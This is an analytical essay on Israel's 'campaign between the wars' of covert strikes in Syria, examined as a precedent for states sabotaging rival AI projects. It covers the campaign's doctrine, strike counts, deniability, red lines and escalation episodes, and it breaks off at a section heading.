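# Israel's campaign between the wars as a precedent for continuous sabotage of rival AI projects

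## What was the campaign between the wars, and how did it grow?

The campaign between the wars is Israel's name for a long run of air strikes and covert operations, most of them in Syria, intended to slow its enemies' military buildup without starting a war. The Hebrew acronym is *mabam*, and some English-language writers use CBW. The campaign is usually dated from a strike in January 2013, almost two years into the Syrian civil war. According to foreign reports, Israeli aircraft hit a convoy carrying SA-17 anti-aircraft missiles from Syria to Hezbollah, the Shiite party and armed force in Lebanon. Syria acknowledged an Israeli attack but denied the reports of a convoy. Israel did not claim the strike, but a few days later its defence minister, Ehud Barak, recalled Israel's warning that advanced weapons should not reach Hezbollah and added, "When we say something, we mean it." *The Campaign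 between Wars at a Crossroads*, a study by Shelah and Valensi published in November 2023 by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, is the source for this account.

People who study rivalry between states over advanced AI have begun to ask whether one state could hold back another's project by sabotage. Under a 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten such sabotage to deter bids for dominance. Israel actually struck its enemies' weapons programmes repeatedly for ten years, so its record is evidence of what continuous sabotage can achieve and what it can lead to.

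### The parties and the terms

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) ran the campaign with help from Israel's other security services. They fought the axis of resistance, an Iranian-led alliance that included Hezbollah, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, the Palestinian movement Hamas, the Houthis in Yemen and several Iraqi militias. Iran worked with its partners through the Quds Force, the branch of its Revolutionary Guards that runs operations abroad and arms allied groups. Qasem Soleimani commanded the Quds Force until the United States killed him in early 2020.

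The Syrian war brought these forces close to Israel's border when Iran and Hezbollah went in to keep Assad in power. Shelah and Valensi cite an estimate that about 5,000 Hezbollah fighters fought around the town of al-Qusayr in May 2013. The United States Institute of Peace put Tehran's whole force at up to 20,000 fighters, from Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon, Pakistan and elsewhere. It also counted nearly 40 facilities in Syria with Iranian or allied forces in April 2018. Russia entered the war on Assad's side on 30 September 2015 with fighter aircraft and advanced air defences. From then on, Israeli pilots had to avoid killing Russians, since Russia was not Israel's enemy.

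Israeli officers use the words "preventive" and "preemptive" loosely. A preventive attack aims to stop a capability that may become dangerous later, when no enemy attack is imminent. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. Shapira (2022), in *The Dominance of Prevention in Israeli Strategic Culture*, treats Israel's 1956 war against Egypt as preventive, because Israel feared that the balance of power was turning against it. He finds preventive motives even in the 1967 war, which most writers call preemptive. In January 2021 Aviv Kochavi, then the IDF's chief of staff, called the campaign between the wars a "preemptive war". By these definitions it was preventive, because a missile on a truck in Syria posed a danger in some future war rather than an immediate one.

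Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making a threat that is carried out only if the opponent acts. The campaign combined deterrence with prevention. A strike that destroys a shipment of missiles eliminates them whatever the enemy thinks, but whether it deters the next shipment depends entirely on what the enemy concludes. The IDF wanted both effects, and in its 2015 strategy, available in English as the Belfer Center's *Israel Defense Forces Strategy Document*, it planned to carry out many of its deterrent actions within the campaign.

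### What Israel had done before

Israel had used force between its wars since the 1950s. When infiltrators from Jordan and Egypt killed Israelis, the army sent elite infantry across the border to raid villages and army bases in reprisal. Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, defined the raids' aim as "punishment and deterrence". Many were short; Operation Black Arrow, in February 1955, lasted one night. *The Fly on the Elephant's Back*, an April 2021 article by Brigadier General Ortal, who headed the IDF's Dado Center for military studies, gives two reasons why Israel could repeat such raids hundreds of times. The raids did not affect the home front or the economy, and the Arab governments knew that if they escalated, the IDF would mobilise and win.

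Raids of this sort were coercive. They left most of the enemy's weapons in place and aimed to deter their use. Attacks on the weapons themselves were rarer because, as Shelah and Valensi explain, Israeli leaders expected them to lead to war. Israel made exceptions for weapons that would change the overall military balance, and then it acted covertly or struck once. In the early 1960s, when German scientists were developing long-range missiles in Egypt, Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, used violence against them, planted damaging stories in the press and put pressure on the German government. In 1981, after covert disruption had failed to stop Iraq's nuclear project, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osiraq reactor near Baghdad. The United Nations condemned the raid, and it caused a crisis with Washington. Israel's policy of using force to deny its enemies nuclear weapons is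 now named after Menachem Begin, the prime minister at the time. In 2007 Israel destroyed another reactor, which North Koreans had built in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. Israel said nothing publicly about the strike for a decade, and Syria did not respond.

A closer forerunner, at least in its rhythm, came from the West Bank. In the years after a large Israeli operation there in 2002, officers in the IDF's Central Command developed a strategy they called "mowing the lawn". The Israeli scholars Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir described it in 2013 as a patient strategy of attrition for conflicts that Israel cannot resolve. Force will not change the enemy's goals in such conflicts, so the army repeatedly reduces the enemy's capabilities and hopes for temporary deterrence at best. Nitzan Alon, a former head of the IDF's Operations Directorate, later wrote with Dana Preisler-Swery that this was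 in essence already a campaign between wars.

### From single strikes to a doctrine

The idea of treating the time between wars as a campaign in its own right appeared in print three months before the convoy strike. In *The Concept of the Campaign Between Wars*, Shay Shabtai (2012), a colonel in the Planning Directorate, pointed out that the IDF spends most of its time between wars but had no operating concept for that time, only a collection of principles, some of them outdated. Shabtai wanted the army to write a combat doctrine for it, both for the General Staff and at the national level.

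The army did so in August 2015, when a new chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, published the IDF Strategy, the first formal defence doctrine that the IDF had made public. The document divides the army's activity into three states: routine, emergency and war. The campaign between the wars sits under routine, beside ordinary border security. The IDF gave it four aims:

- to weaken the enemy's sources of strength;
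- to limit the enemy's military buildup;
- to create the best conditions for victory in a future war;
- to create legitimacy for Israel's actions and deny it to the enemy's.

Most of the work was to be covert, with some open action to show "the limits of Israel's restraint". The campaign combined bombing with economic, legal, media and political measures. In a short passage near the end of the same chapter, the IDF also outlined operations against states that don't border Israel. These would involve covert action, with air power and special forces, and would stay below the threshold of war but include attacks inside the target country. The IDF named no state in the passage, but Iran is the only distant one in the document's list of threats, so the extension of the campaign to Iranian soil was in writing in 2015.

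Eisenkot issued a new version in April 2018. The campaign now had its own chapter and had become the main tool of what the IDF called its "prevention and influence" approach. Alon and Preisler-Swery (2019), in *The Campaigns Between the Wars in the IDF*, use that phrase as the definition of the campaign, adding only that it is a way of using force short of war. The list of aims had grown to five:

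- to reduce existing and emerging threats;
- to put off the next war and create better conditions for winning it;
- to maintain and strengthen deterrence;
- to raise the value of Israel, and of the IDF in particular, as an asset;
- to keep the IDF's freedom of operation and reduce the enemy's.

The 2018 list is more ambitious and much harder to check, because an army can't measure its own value as an asset as easily as it can count the missiles it has destroyed. The last aim is also partly circular, since it makes the ability to keep striking one of the reasons to strike. Some of the later attacks on Syrian air defences seem to have had that purpose.

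The IDF's doctrine tended to follow its practice. The IDF adopted the concept after two and a half years of strikes, and it added to the list of aims after the strikes had spread to new targets. Shelah and Valensi suspect that the IDF took a series of tactical opportunities and gave them strategic meaning afterwards. An organisational change supports this suspicion. Under Eisenkot, the lead passed from the Air Force to Military Intelligence, whose research division then had to concentrate on intelligence for operations. Some people inside the IDF complained that urgent work was displacing important work.

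Eisenkot and Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, called the campaign "a fundamental change in the pattern of Israeli security operations" in *The Campaign Between Wars*, a 2019 paper for the Washington Institute. They argued that Israel had long known only two modes, preparing for war and waging it, until the 2006 war in Lebanon and a changing set of enemies pushed the IDF to develop a third. Ortal instead saw the campaign as a new form, "original and full of vitality", of what Israelis have always called routine security. He granted that the new strikes were preventive and made on Israel's initiative, while the earlier reprisal raids answered attacks and aimed to coerce. But he argued that the method was the same, since both did limited damage, needed no call-up of reserves, and were short enough to repeat many times without much risk of a major escalation. Israeli raids in Lebanon in the 1970s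 had even targeted training bases and weapons depots.

Ortal was arguing against officers who wanted to shift money and other resources from the forces that win wars to the forces that fly these strikes. The case for that shift is stronger if the campaign is a distinct activity in its own right. He seems to be right about method, but he somewhat neglects the campaign's combination of repetition and prevention. Before 2013, Israel used repeated operations to punish and single operations to prevent, and it mostly reserved prevention for weapons that it regarded as a threat to its existence. Afterwards it used repeated operations to prevent, and did so against conventional arms. Shapira calls the older kind "strategic prevention" and the newer kind "operational prevention", which is the closer precedent for continuous sabotage of a rival's projects.

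### Three stages

At first the strikes were few and had a narrow purpose. In 2013 and 2014 Israel targeted shipments of anti-aircraft missiles, Russian-made P-800 Oniks anti-ship missiles, and Fateh-110 or Scud-D surface-to-surface missiles. It decided for itself which weapons were "game-changing" and let convoys of anti-tank missiles and ordinary rockets pass. In 2014 and 2015 it turned its attention to the precision project, the effort to give Hezbollah accurate guided missiles. When the Russians arrived in late 2015, the strikes slowed for more than a year, and most of the remaining ones fell in the Qalamoun Mountains, on the Syrian side of the Lebanese border.

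The number of strikes began to rise again in February 2017, once the IDF had got used to coordinating with the Russians, and the campaign's purpose widened that year. Eisenkot later recalled telling the cabinet that Soleimani meant to place 100,000 Shiite fighters along Israel's borders and that the Iranians were on the way to controlling Syria. He recommended a campaign against the Quds Force. On 2 December 2017 a strike hit a militia base at al-Kiswah, after the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his defence minister had publicly warned that Israel would not accept an Iranian military presence in Syria. Israel was now targeting bases, depots and militias as well as convoys. Şaban (2023), in *Israel's Response to Iran in Syria*, counted nine attacks in 2018 alone on six Syrian airports, four of them military. Israel left Deir ez-Zor in the far east alone, although Iran's allies largely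 controlled the province. Şaban attributes this to distance and to the American forces nearby.

Towards the end of Eisenkot's term, in early 2019, some Israelis came to see the campaign as one against Iran itself. Netanyahu argued that there was little point in hitting the cat's paws instead of the cat. Naftali Bennett, who replaced him as prime minister in 2021, reportedly reached the same conclusion. From 2019 the campaign also extended to the sea, where it targeted weapons shipments and Iranian oil shipments to Syria that helped to pay for Hezbollah. Israel was reportedly behind attacks in 2021 on two Iranian vessels, the *Shahr-e-Kord* and the *Saviz*. Iran retaliated against merchant ships with Israeli connections, and Israel did less at sea afterwards. Israel also reportedly carried out strikes in Iraq and sabotage inside Iran, some of it unrelated to the nuclear programme.

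In Syria, Israel also began to target the Syrian state. INSS's *Five Good Years for the Campaign between Wars in Syria* (July 2022) describes an aim that the campaign did not have in its early years, which was to divide Damascus from Tehran. The idea was that Assad might restrain the Iranians if their presence harmed his own state. Israel's earlier airport strikes had targeted warehouses or other spots linked to a shipment, but four strikes in 2022 temporarily closed the international airports of Damascus and Aleppo. Shelah and Valensi doubt that Assad could have changed Iran's behaviour even if he had wanted to.

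Şaban argues that the campaign grew in response to Iran's expansion in Syria. As Assad's forces retook the south with Russian help, Iranian-backed groups moved into what had been a buffer of rebel territory. Attacks in the south made up 8 percent of all the operations in his count while the rebels held the area, and 52 percent after they lost it. Shelah and Valensi put more weight on Israel's own appetite for such operations, which grew with every success. Şaban's explanation fits the rise from 2017 to 2019 well. It fits the years after 2020 less well, because strikes reached their highest level then even though, by INSS's assessment, the Iranian military presence had shrunk and Soleimani's successors had no organised plan for Syria. The strikes may have caused that decline, but if Israel was only responding to Iran, one would expect it to have then eased off, and instead it found new targets.

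### Counting the strikes

Shelah and Valensi give the following numbers of attacks in Syria for each year:

| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 18 | 22 | 36 | 36 | 33 |

The campaign included 167 attacks in ten years, 145 of them in the last five. At its height, there were about three attacks a month.

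Eden Kaduri's *The Campaign between the Wars in Syria* (INSS, March 2023) sorts the attacks of 2022 by target. Pro-Iranian militias accounted for 30 percent, Hezbollah for 15 percent, and weapons in transit, the campaign's original target, for only 9 percent. The rest, a little under half, hit the Syrian state. Of those state targets, 52 percent belonged to the Syrian army, 29 percent were airfields, ports and other national infrastructure, and 19 percent had links to the defence ministry, which makes arms. Shelah and Valensi found a similar pattern for 2023 in a study they finished before October. Syrian state targets made up 47 percent, Iranian targets 24 percent, and Hezbollah and weapons transfers together 29 percent. Kaduri attributes the small share of attacks on weapons in transit to the difficulty of finding convoys in time, compared with fixed buildings, and doesn't think Iran was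 sending fewer shipments.

Her percentages may also help explain why the totals differ. Four attacks on weapons transfers made up 9 percent, and six on infrastructure made up 29 percent of the Syrian state's share. Her figures fit a total of 46, not the 33 attacks of that year. Most likely the breakdown counts targets, and some attacks had more than one. Şaban, who says he counts targets, arrives at 48 for 2022. His total and the INSS researchers' differ by about half, though they agree fairly closely on what happened. The totals are much closer for the early years, when an attack usually meant one convoy or one depot. He has 14 strikes up to the end of 2016, and they have 15.

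Other totals are much further apart. *Countering Iran in the Gray Zone* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reports more than 200 airstrikes on over 1,000 targets between 2011 and April 2020, most of them after early 2017. The INSS series lists 62 attacks up to the end of 2019. The Israeli Air Force claimed in September 2018 that it had made over 200 strikes on Iranian targets in 2017 and 2018, while INSS lists 25 for those two years. When the Air Force commander Amikam Norkin left his post in 2022, The Jerusalem Post reported 408 missions in five years that used more than 5,500 munitions against 1,200 targets.

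Part of the difference again comes from the unit counted. Norkin's figures work out at about three targets per mission, so counting targets gives a larger total, as one chief of staff did when he reported "over 500 targets this year, on all fronts", according to Crisis Group. But the unit can't explain everything, because 408 missions are still more than three times the 119 attacks that INSS recorded from 2017 to 2021. Geography explains some of the rest, since INSS counted only Syria and the Air Force also flew elsewhere. The New Arab says that the 408 missions include the bombing of Gaza in May 2021, although the Air Force's own total of 174 targets for that year seems too low to include eleven days of heavy bombing.

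Sources also differ on when the campaign began. Shelah and Valensi date it from 2013, and CNAS dates it from the outbreak of the Syrian war in 2011. An October 2019 Al-Monitor article implied that the campaign was almost three years old, while Eisenkot and Siboni traced the change in Israeli practice back to 2006.

The counts probably differ mainly because of who made them. Kaduri used only public reports, and warns that her data may be inaccurate for that reason. An attack on a remote depot that neither side mentioned would be missing from her data but would appear in the Air Force's log. Al-Monitor describes how Israeli officials went from taking extreme care not to mention the campaign to bragging about the number of attacks, and officials who brag have no reason to choose the smaller figure. The INSS series applies one method to every year, so it is the better guide to how the pace changed,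 though it is closer to a minimum than to a total. Only the Air Force's figures show the amount of force used.

The campaign used far fewer munitions than the wars that followed. Israel used 586 in all of 2021. It used more than 330 in just the opening attacks of its 12-day air offensive against Iran in June 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). The campaign used 5,500 munitions over Norkin's five years, while the Air Force dropped 135,000 bombs in the wars that began on 7 October 2023, according to an IDF announcement reported by The Jerusalem Post.

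## How did the strikes go on for a decade without open war?

Every strike carried some risk of starting the war that the IDF wanted to put off. Eisenkot held that the doctrine would have failed if the campaign drew Israel into an all-out war, or even a war of attrition. The IDF therefore planned each operation around the enemy's likely reaction as well as the target. No full-scale war broke out in the north for about ten years, largely because of Israel's care and circumstances in Syria that Israel had not created and could not prolong.

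### One strike, step by step

*The Campaign between Wars* (Yadlin and Orion, 2019), an INSS article published at the end of August, gives the clearest account of the rules. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Military Intelligence, and Orion thought Israel was breaking those rules, and they compared a burst of Israeli attacks that month with earlier practice. Their article, the lessons CNAS drew for the United States, and Shelah and Valensi's history together show roughly how an operation went.

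Israel first had to find targets worth hitting, such as convoys, depots or workshops. CNAS advises against running such a campaign anywhere the attacker lacks intelligence superiority, mainly because analysts need enough information to predict how each party will respond. Good intelligence also lets an air force bomb one warehouse instead of a whole base, which leaves the enemy with less to avenge.

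Then Israel had to decide whether the weapon mattered enough. Letting anti-tank missiles and ordinary rockets through saved effort and probably also gave Hezbollah less reason to go to war. Hezbollah could still acquire most of what it wanted, so no single strike threatened its existence, and it had a growing arsenal to lose in a war. For the weapons that did matter, Lappin writes in *Israel's Balancing Act*, a commentary from early 2020, that the Air Force, Military Intelligence and the General Staff had to keep assessing two risks. A strike might lead to escalation, but holding back might leave Iran's allies with more precise firepower than many national armies have. Lappin thought inaction was worse, but that the choice was getting harder because Israel wanted long periods of calm as well as weaker enemies, and Iran had begun to promise retaliation.

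The IDF spread its strikes out over time and across different places so that the enemy could "cool off" between them, as Yadlin and Orion put it. It also tried to kill few people. CNAS lists deliberately limiting casualties, among enemy fighters as well as civilians, as one of the campaign's lessons. Precision weapons helped because they let Israel destroy equipment without aiming at people. If a strike only burns out a warehouse, there are no funerals, and the government can pass the damage off as an accident. Israel did not always manage to avoid deaths. Lappin cites reports that alleged Israeli air strikes around Damascus in February 2020 killed 12 people.

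Israeli pilots increasingly fired long-range weapons from beyond the reach of air defences. This protected the crews and probably spared the government public demands for revenge over a dead or captured pilot. The IDF also kept each operation inconspicuous or let it blend in with other air strikes, which was not hard in Syria because several air forces were already bombing there.

After a strike, Israel kept quiet to leave the enemy what Yadlin and Orion call "deniability space", so a Syrian or Hezbollah leader who preferred to ignore the attack could do so without an Israeli announcement contradicting him. Israel was never completely silent, though. Barak's hint after the first convoy strike was the kind of message CNAS recommends, one that is deniable but still sends a clear deterrent signal. Modern War Institute's *Israel's Campaign Between the Wars* considers this recommendation one of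 the more specific lessons in a mostly generic list. CNAS wondered whether Americans could follow it, since Israel has a military censor to help control the public story and the United States does not.

The last step was to watch the reaction and adjust. CNAS describes the campaign's planners as working forwards one step at a time, rather than backwards from the result they wanted, as military planners usually do. The slowdown after the Russians arrived and the later retreat at sea both fit this description. But the enemy was adjusting too. Shelah and Valensi write that when Israel concentrated on air shipments, the smugglers turned to land and sea routes, and when it hit military airfields, they made more use of civilian ones. To keep up, Israel had to move towards targets more likely to provoke a war.

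### Why silence helps

The political scientist Austin Carson has a detailed explanation of why silence can matter even when the victim knows who attacked. His book *Secret Wars* (2018) examines covert intervention in foreign wars and argues that governments hide their part to keep those wars limited. One of his cases is the air war over Korea, which John Schuessler recounts in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). The Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly and to man anti-aircraft guns, and according to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft. American intelligence soon detected them, but Washington chose to keep the secret. Carson calls this collusion, by which he mostly means tacit cooperation, according to a review in Lawfare.

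The argument is that secrecy reduces two dangers: hawks at home demand retaliation once an attack is public, and enemies can misread each other's willingness to keep a war limited. Keeping a fight on what Carson calls the "backstage" gives the hawks less to react to. It also signals restraint to the enemy, because a government that conceals an attack presumably doesn't want a bigger war. War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?* reports Carson's finding that most attempts at concealment fail, in that the governments involved know the truth and only the public doesn't. Even when newspapers have reported everything, a government can still signal restraint by refusing to confirm it.

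Much of this carries over to Syria. If Israel had announced each raid, Assad and Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, would have had to explain to their followers why they were doing nothing. Carson's theory accounted for 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, but he built it on major powers that met in somebody else's war and feared a regional or world war. Israel was bombing its enemies' own weapons and sometimes their men, so those enemies had more reason to hit back than the Americans in Korea had to expose the Soviet pilots.

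*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that plausible deniability, the usual definition of covert action, barely existed even during the Cold War. In its view, what covert actions have in common is that no government acknowledges them, even when people can see them. British officials in the 1960s distinguished "untraceable" operations, which nobody could prove, from "deniable" ones, which ministers thought they could disown in Parliament despite some evidence. Israel mostly did neither and instead refused to comment, which commits a government to less than a false denial does.

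Open secrecy also lets a strike warn one state without forcing a confrontation with another. Cormac and Aldrich say that Israel's 2007 attack on the Syrian reactor was meant to show Iran its resolve, which required that nobody believe Israel was innocent. The official silence let Syria avoid a confrontation. Such signals can fail, as when British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s and news of the raids spread so poorly within the Indonesian army that they did not deter as the British had intended. Cormac and Aldrich also warn that ambiguity and rumour may help the attacker at first but raise tension in the long run.

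The reviewers in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable admired Carson's book but found gaps in it. Dan Reiter asked why a denial that nobody believes should matter, and thought the answer lay in social psychology that the book doesn't explore. Schuessler suspected that moderate stakes explain much of the secrecy, arguing that major powers fight in secret over things they can tolerate losing. That objection is directly relevant to Israel's campaign. Hezbollah could tolerate losing a convoy and Israel could tolerate missing one, but a large arsenal of precise missiles raised the stakes for both. Jessica Weeks pointed out that a leader who acts in secret may look passive to voters. Carson conceded this in his reply and added that partial exposure can reassure hawks that their leader is doing something, so the theory also explains why a government might be tempted to talk about its covert actions.

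Experimental evidence is more mixed. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to choose a response to a hypothetical attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and local civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no named sponsor, and it used either weapons or a cyberattack. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force, or a proxy's attack by targeting the sponsor. By that measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after an armed one. But responses to deniable attacks were milder in absolute terms. When the attacker was the Iranian army, 27 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 7 percent when it was a group sponsored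 by Iran.

The first result partly reflects the study's design, because an armed attack by Iran's army was already at the top of the scale, which left no room to escalate. The study shows that the cadets did not choose at random, but this doesn't remove the asymmetry. It also didn't test Israel's actual approach of sending its own air force and saying nothing. The result still suggests that deniability is better at keeping retaliation small than at preventing it. Many cadets preferred to respond in kind, as Nasrallah did.

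### When officials began to boast

If silence works as Carson thinks, boasting should make retaliation more likely. Once the attacker publicly claims a strike, the target's leader can no longer ignore it, and his hawks can use the claim to argue for retaliation. The claim also makes the attacker's limits harder to judge, since a government that celebrates one strike may want more than a destroyed convoy. Cormac and Aldrich's distinction implies that hints are less likely to provoke retaliation than open claims, because the target can still ignore a hint.

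By 2019, according to Al-Monitor, the officials bragging about the strikes included the Air Force commander, the chief of staff and Netanyahu. Eisenkot told The New York Times in January 2019 that Soleimani had made a mistake by choosing a playground where he was relatively weak. Some officials even disclosed a little about operations inside Iran. Former senior officials criticised such statements, and many Israelis thought they were aimed at voters, as the country was entering a long political crisis with repeated elections. Cormac and Aldrich observe that leaders like to associate themselves with secret operations because it makes them look tough, and that President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 percent after the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

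The expected wave of retaliation did not come at once, even as the strikes multiplied. According to Shelah and Valensi, until 2022 the Iranians respected Assad's demand that they not respond from Syrian territory, although the Quds Force fired about 20 rockets towards Israel in May 2018. Either publicity mattered less than the theory implies, or the enemy's reasons for restraint outweighed it. The strikes also spread to new targets in those years, so the effect of publicity is hard to isolate.

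### Red lines and the "realm of containment"

Israel and Hezbollah never negotiated the limits of their conflict. They announced some and showed others through which actions they retaliated against and which they tolerated. Israel's red line was the transfer to Hezbollah of weapons it considered game-changing. Hezbollah's red lines were attacks inside Lebanon, whose sovereignty it professes to defend, and the killing of its men in Syria. The memory of the 2006 war underpinned these limits, and each side had deterred the other since then with few breaches. Lebanon became an "immunity area" that Israel mostly refrained from striking because it feared retaliation.

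The red lines were vaguer than they sound, and each side interpreted them at its own convenience, especially when a violation didn't seem worth a war. Shelah and Valensi call the resulting grey area a "realm of containment", in which one side can use force without setting off a large-scale eruption, and sometimes without any response at all. The vagueness helped because a leader could decide afterwards that nobody had quite crossed his line, when a precise one would have forced him to act or admit that he was bluffing.

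But both sides practiced containment. Hezbollah could absorb a strike, and Israel had to tolerate much of Hezbollah's buildup, which led Hezbollah to conclude that Israel was afraid of war. Shelah and Valensi argue that this belief made miscalculation more likely, because each side counted on the other to hold back.

### Quneitra, January 2015

On 18 January 2015 an air strike near Quneitra, on the Syrian side of the Golan Heights, killed six Hezbollah men and an Iranian general. One of the six was Jihad Mughniyeh, whose late father, Imad, had been Hezbollah's chief of staff. Israel did not take responsibility, but this time its silence did not let Hezbollah ignore the attack. Aircraft had struck in daylight and killed the son of one of the movement's most famous commanders. Nasrallah could hardly treat that as an accident or as none of Hezbollah's concern, and he promised revenge.

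Hezbollah retaliated ten days later, firing anti-tank missiles at an Israeli convoy near Mount Dov, by the Lebanese border, and killing two soldiers of the Givati infantry brigade. Israel's return fire killed a member of UNIFIL, the United Nations force in southern Lebanon, and both sides then stopped.

Two days after the ambush, Nasrallah presented it in a speech as a copy of the Israeli strike. "They killed us in broad daylight, we killed them in broad daylight," he said, noting that both sides had struck at about 11:30 in the morning and aimed at two cars. He added that his movement did not want war but was not afraid of one. By stressing the likeness, he told his followers that Hezbollah had fully answered the strike, and he signaled to Israel that Hezbollah would do nothing more unless Israel struck again. The death tolls did not have to match for this to work. Hezbollah and Iran had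 lost seven men, and Israel had lost two.

The exchange that the IDF named Winter Sun is weak evidence that both sides knew exactly how far to go, because it did not escalate further partly through restraint and partly because of where the missiles hit. By various reports, Hezbollah fired between four and seven Kornets, heavy guided missiles designed to destroy tanks, at vehicles with soldiers in them. Nasrallah could choose the hour and the number of vehicles, but not how many men each missile would kill. Had more of the soldiers died, Israel would probably have hit back much harder, and Hezbollah's leaders knew from 2006 where that could lead. Shelah and Valensi conclude that Hezbollah was willing to give up control of events to defend its red lines, even at the risk of an escalation it did not want.

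### Beirut, August 2019

Four and a half years later, Israel crossed both of Hezbollah's lines in a single night. An air strike at Aqraba, near Damascus, killed Hezbollah men. Israel said the Quds Force had been preparing their team to launch explosive drones from the Golan. In Dahiyeh, Hezbollah's stronghold in southern Beirut, one of two explosive drones blew up and damaged a Hezbollah office. Media reports later identified the target as equipment for the precision project, including a mixer for missile propellant. Over the previous month, four weapons depots belonging to Shiite militias in Iraq had also exploded. American officials blamed Israel for at least some of those explosions, though others suggested summer heat and poor safety as causes.

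Yadlin and Orion, writing before Hezbollah had replied, saw this as a departure from the old rules on where strikes took place, how quickly they followed one another and how public they were. The Beirut target was apparently in temporary storage and about to be moved to a protected site, so Israel had little time to hit it. This shows a weakness in the method, because an attacker can space out its strikes only if the targets will still be vulnerable later, and the most important ones may not be.

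The publicity is harder to justify on operational grounds. After the Aqraba strike, with an Israeli election a few weeks away, Netanyahu made a televised statement on the Golan Heights with the chief of staff beside him, and the IDF's spokesmen taunted Soleimani on Twitter. Yadlin and Orion thought a short, dry bulletin would have been enough to justify stopping the drone team. Israel made no formal comment on the Beirut attack in the first days, but leaks about the propellant mixer soon revealed what it had done. Yadlin and Orion feared that these leaks would humiliate Hezbollah and push it to respond.

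Lebanon's president and prime minister called the drones a declaration of war. Nasrallah called the Israeli performance boastful and said this was the first open attack in Lebanon since the 2006 war. He mainly argued that if Hezbollah let the attack pass because nobody had died in Beirut, it would set a precedent, and explosive drones would arrive every couple of days. He promised a response so forcefully that it would have been difficult for him to do nothing.

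A few days later Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli outpost and at a military ambulance carrying soldiers. The missiles missed and no soldiers were killed, so Israel had no need to escalate and the crisis passed. Shelah and Valensi see the same willingness to risk a wider war as in 2015, and the outcome again depended on where a few missiles landed.

Israel talked more and Hezbollah retaliated, which appears to fit Carson's theory. Publicity probably narrowed Nasrallah's choices. But Israel had also crossed two red lines by killing Hezbollah's men and bombing its headquarters district, and Hezbollah would likely have responded in some way even without the publicity. In 2015, it had retaliated even though Israel said nothing.

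### Keeping clear of the Russians

After Russian forces arrived in Syria in September 2015, Israeli strikes also risked killing Russians, and a Russian crew could mistake an Israeli raid for an attack on itself. At its peak, the Russian force had about 70 fighter aircraft, some 4,000 soldiers and S-400 air defence missiles, and it operated from the Khmeimim air base and the port of Tartus.

The Israeli and Russian militaries set up a deconfliction system, through which forces in the same area communicate to avoid accidental clashes. It began as a tactical arrangement to keep their aircraft apart and grew into a channel for strategic consultation, including a three-way forum with the United States. Israel also used the Russians to pass messages to Assad. Shelah and Valensi judge that the system worked in most cases. It could work because the two countries' aims were compatible. Russia wanted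 to keep Assad in power, and Israel wanted to destroy Iranian weapons, which it could mostly do without endangering him.

Some Israelis hoped Moscow might also restrain Iran. Russia took only limited and inconsistent steps to do so. It lacked the means to expel the Iranians, and their presence gave it something to bargain with. The arrangement also made Israel dependent on Russian goodwill. In the first months after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Israel's government took an evasive position on the war, citing the Air Force's need for freedom of action over Syria. Shelah and Valensi criticise this justification as a narrow tactical consideration in an event of global importance.

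Syrian air defence crews were a weak point in deconfliction. The Russians learned of Israeli raids through it, but Syrian crews still fired at the Israeli aircraft, and by 2018 Russian commanders on the ground were encouraging Syria to respond more firmly. That February, Syrian anti-aircraft fire brought down an Israeli F-16. On 17 September, Israeli aircraft attacked a site near Latakia, close to Khmeimim. Syrian crews fired at them with an old S-200 system and hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane instead, killing all 15 people on board.

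Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel, saying it had given less than a minute's warning and used the larger plane as cover. The IDF blamed Syria and said its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the missile struck. President Putin called it a chain of tragic accidents, which gave both governments a way to avoid a confrontation. Russia then supplied Syria with the more modern S-300 air defence system, but it did not close Syrian airspace to Israel, and INSS counted more attacks in 2019 than in 2018. The hotline between Russia and Israel had not prevented the accident, even though both governments were cautious, because a Syrian crew fired the missile, but it did give them a working relationship to rely on afterwards.

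### What Israel did not control

In the campaign's first years, Assad's government was fighting for survival in a civil war and did not respond to the strikes. It had little to gain from opening a second front against a much stronger air force, and every soldier and missile battery had a more urgent use. Israel's silence made it easier for Assad to do nothing, but he would have had good reasons to do nothing anyway. A state that wanted to copy the campaign, against AI projects or anything else, could space out its strikes and stay silent about them, but it could not arrange for its target to be in the middle of a civil war.

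Hezbollah was in a similar position. It had sent most of its fighting force to Syria, and in 2015, the year of the Quneitra strike, it lost 313 fighters there. A second war with Israel would have threatened both Assad's survival and Hezbollah's base in Lebanon, so Nasrallah had a strong interest in replying in a way that would end the exchange. Iran also wanted Assad to survive, which helps explain why it mostly respected his demand that it not retaliate from Syrian territory.

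These reasons weakened as Assad won. Hezbollah's losses in Syria fell to 25 in 2018, which freed men and attention for its conflict with Israel. Once the Syrian government had recovered most of the country, it cared more about looking sovereign. In December 2022, after Israel had repeatedly struck Syrian airports, a columnist in the state newspaper al-Watan wrote that the attacks crossed red lines and that the public now expected a response.

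## Did the strikes keep advanced weapons from Hezbollah?

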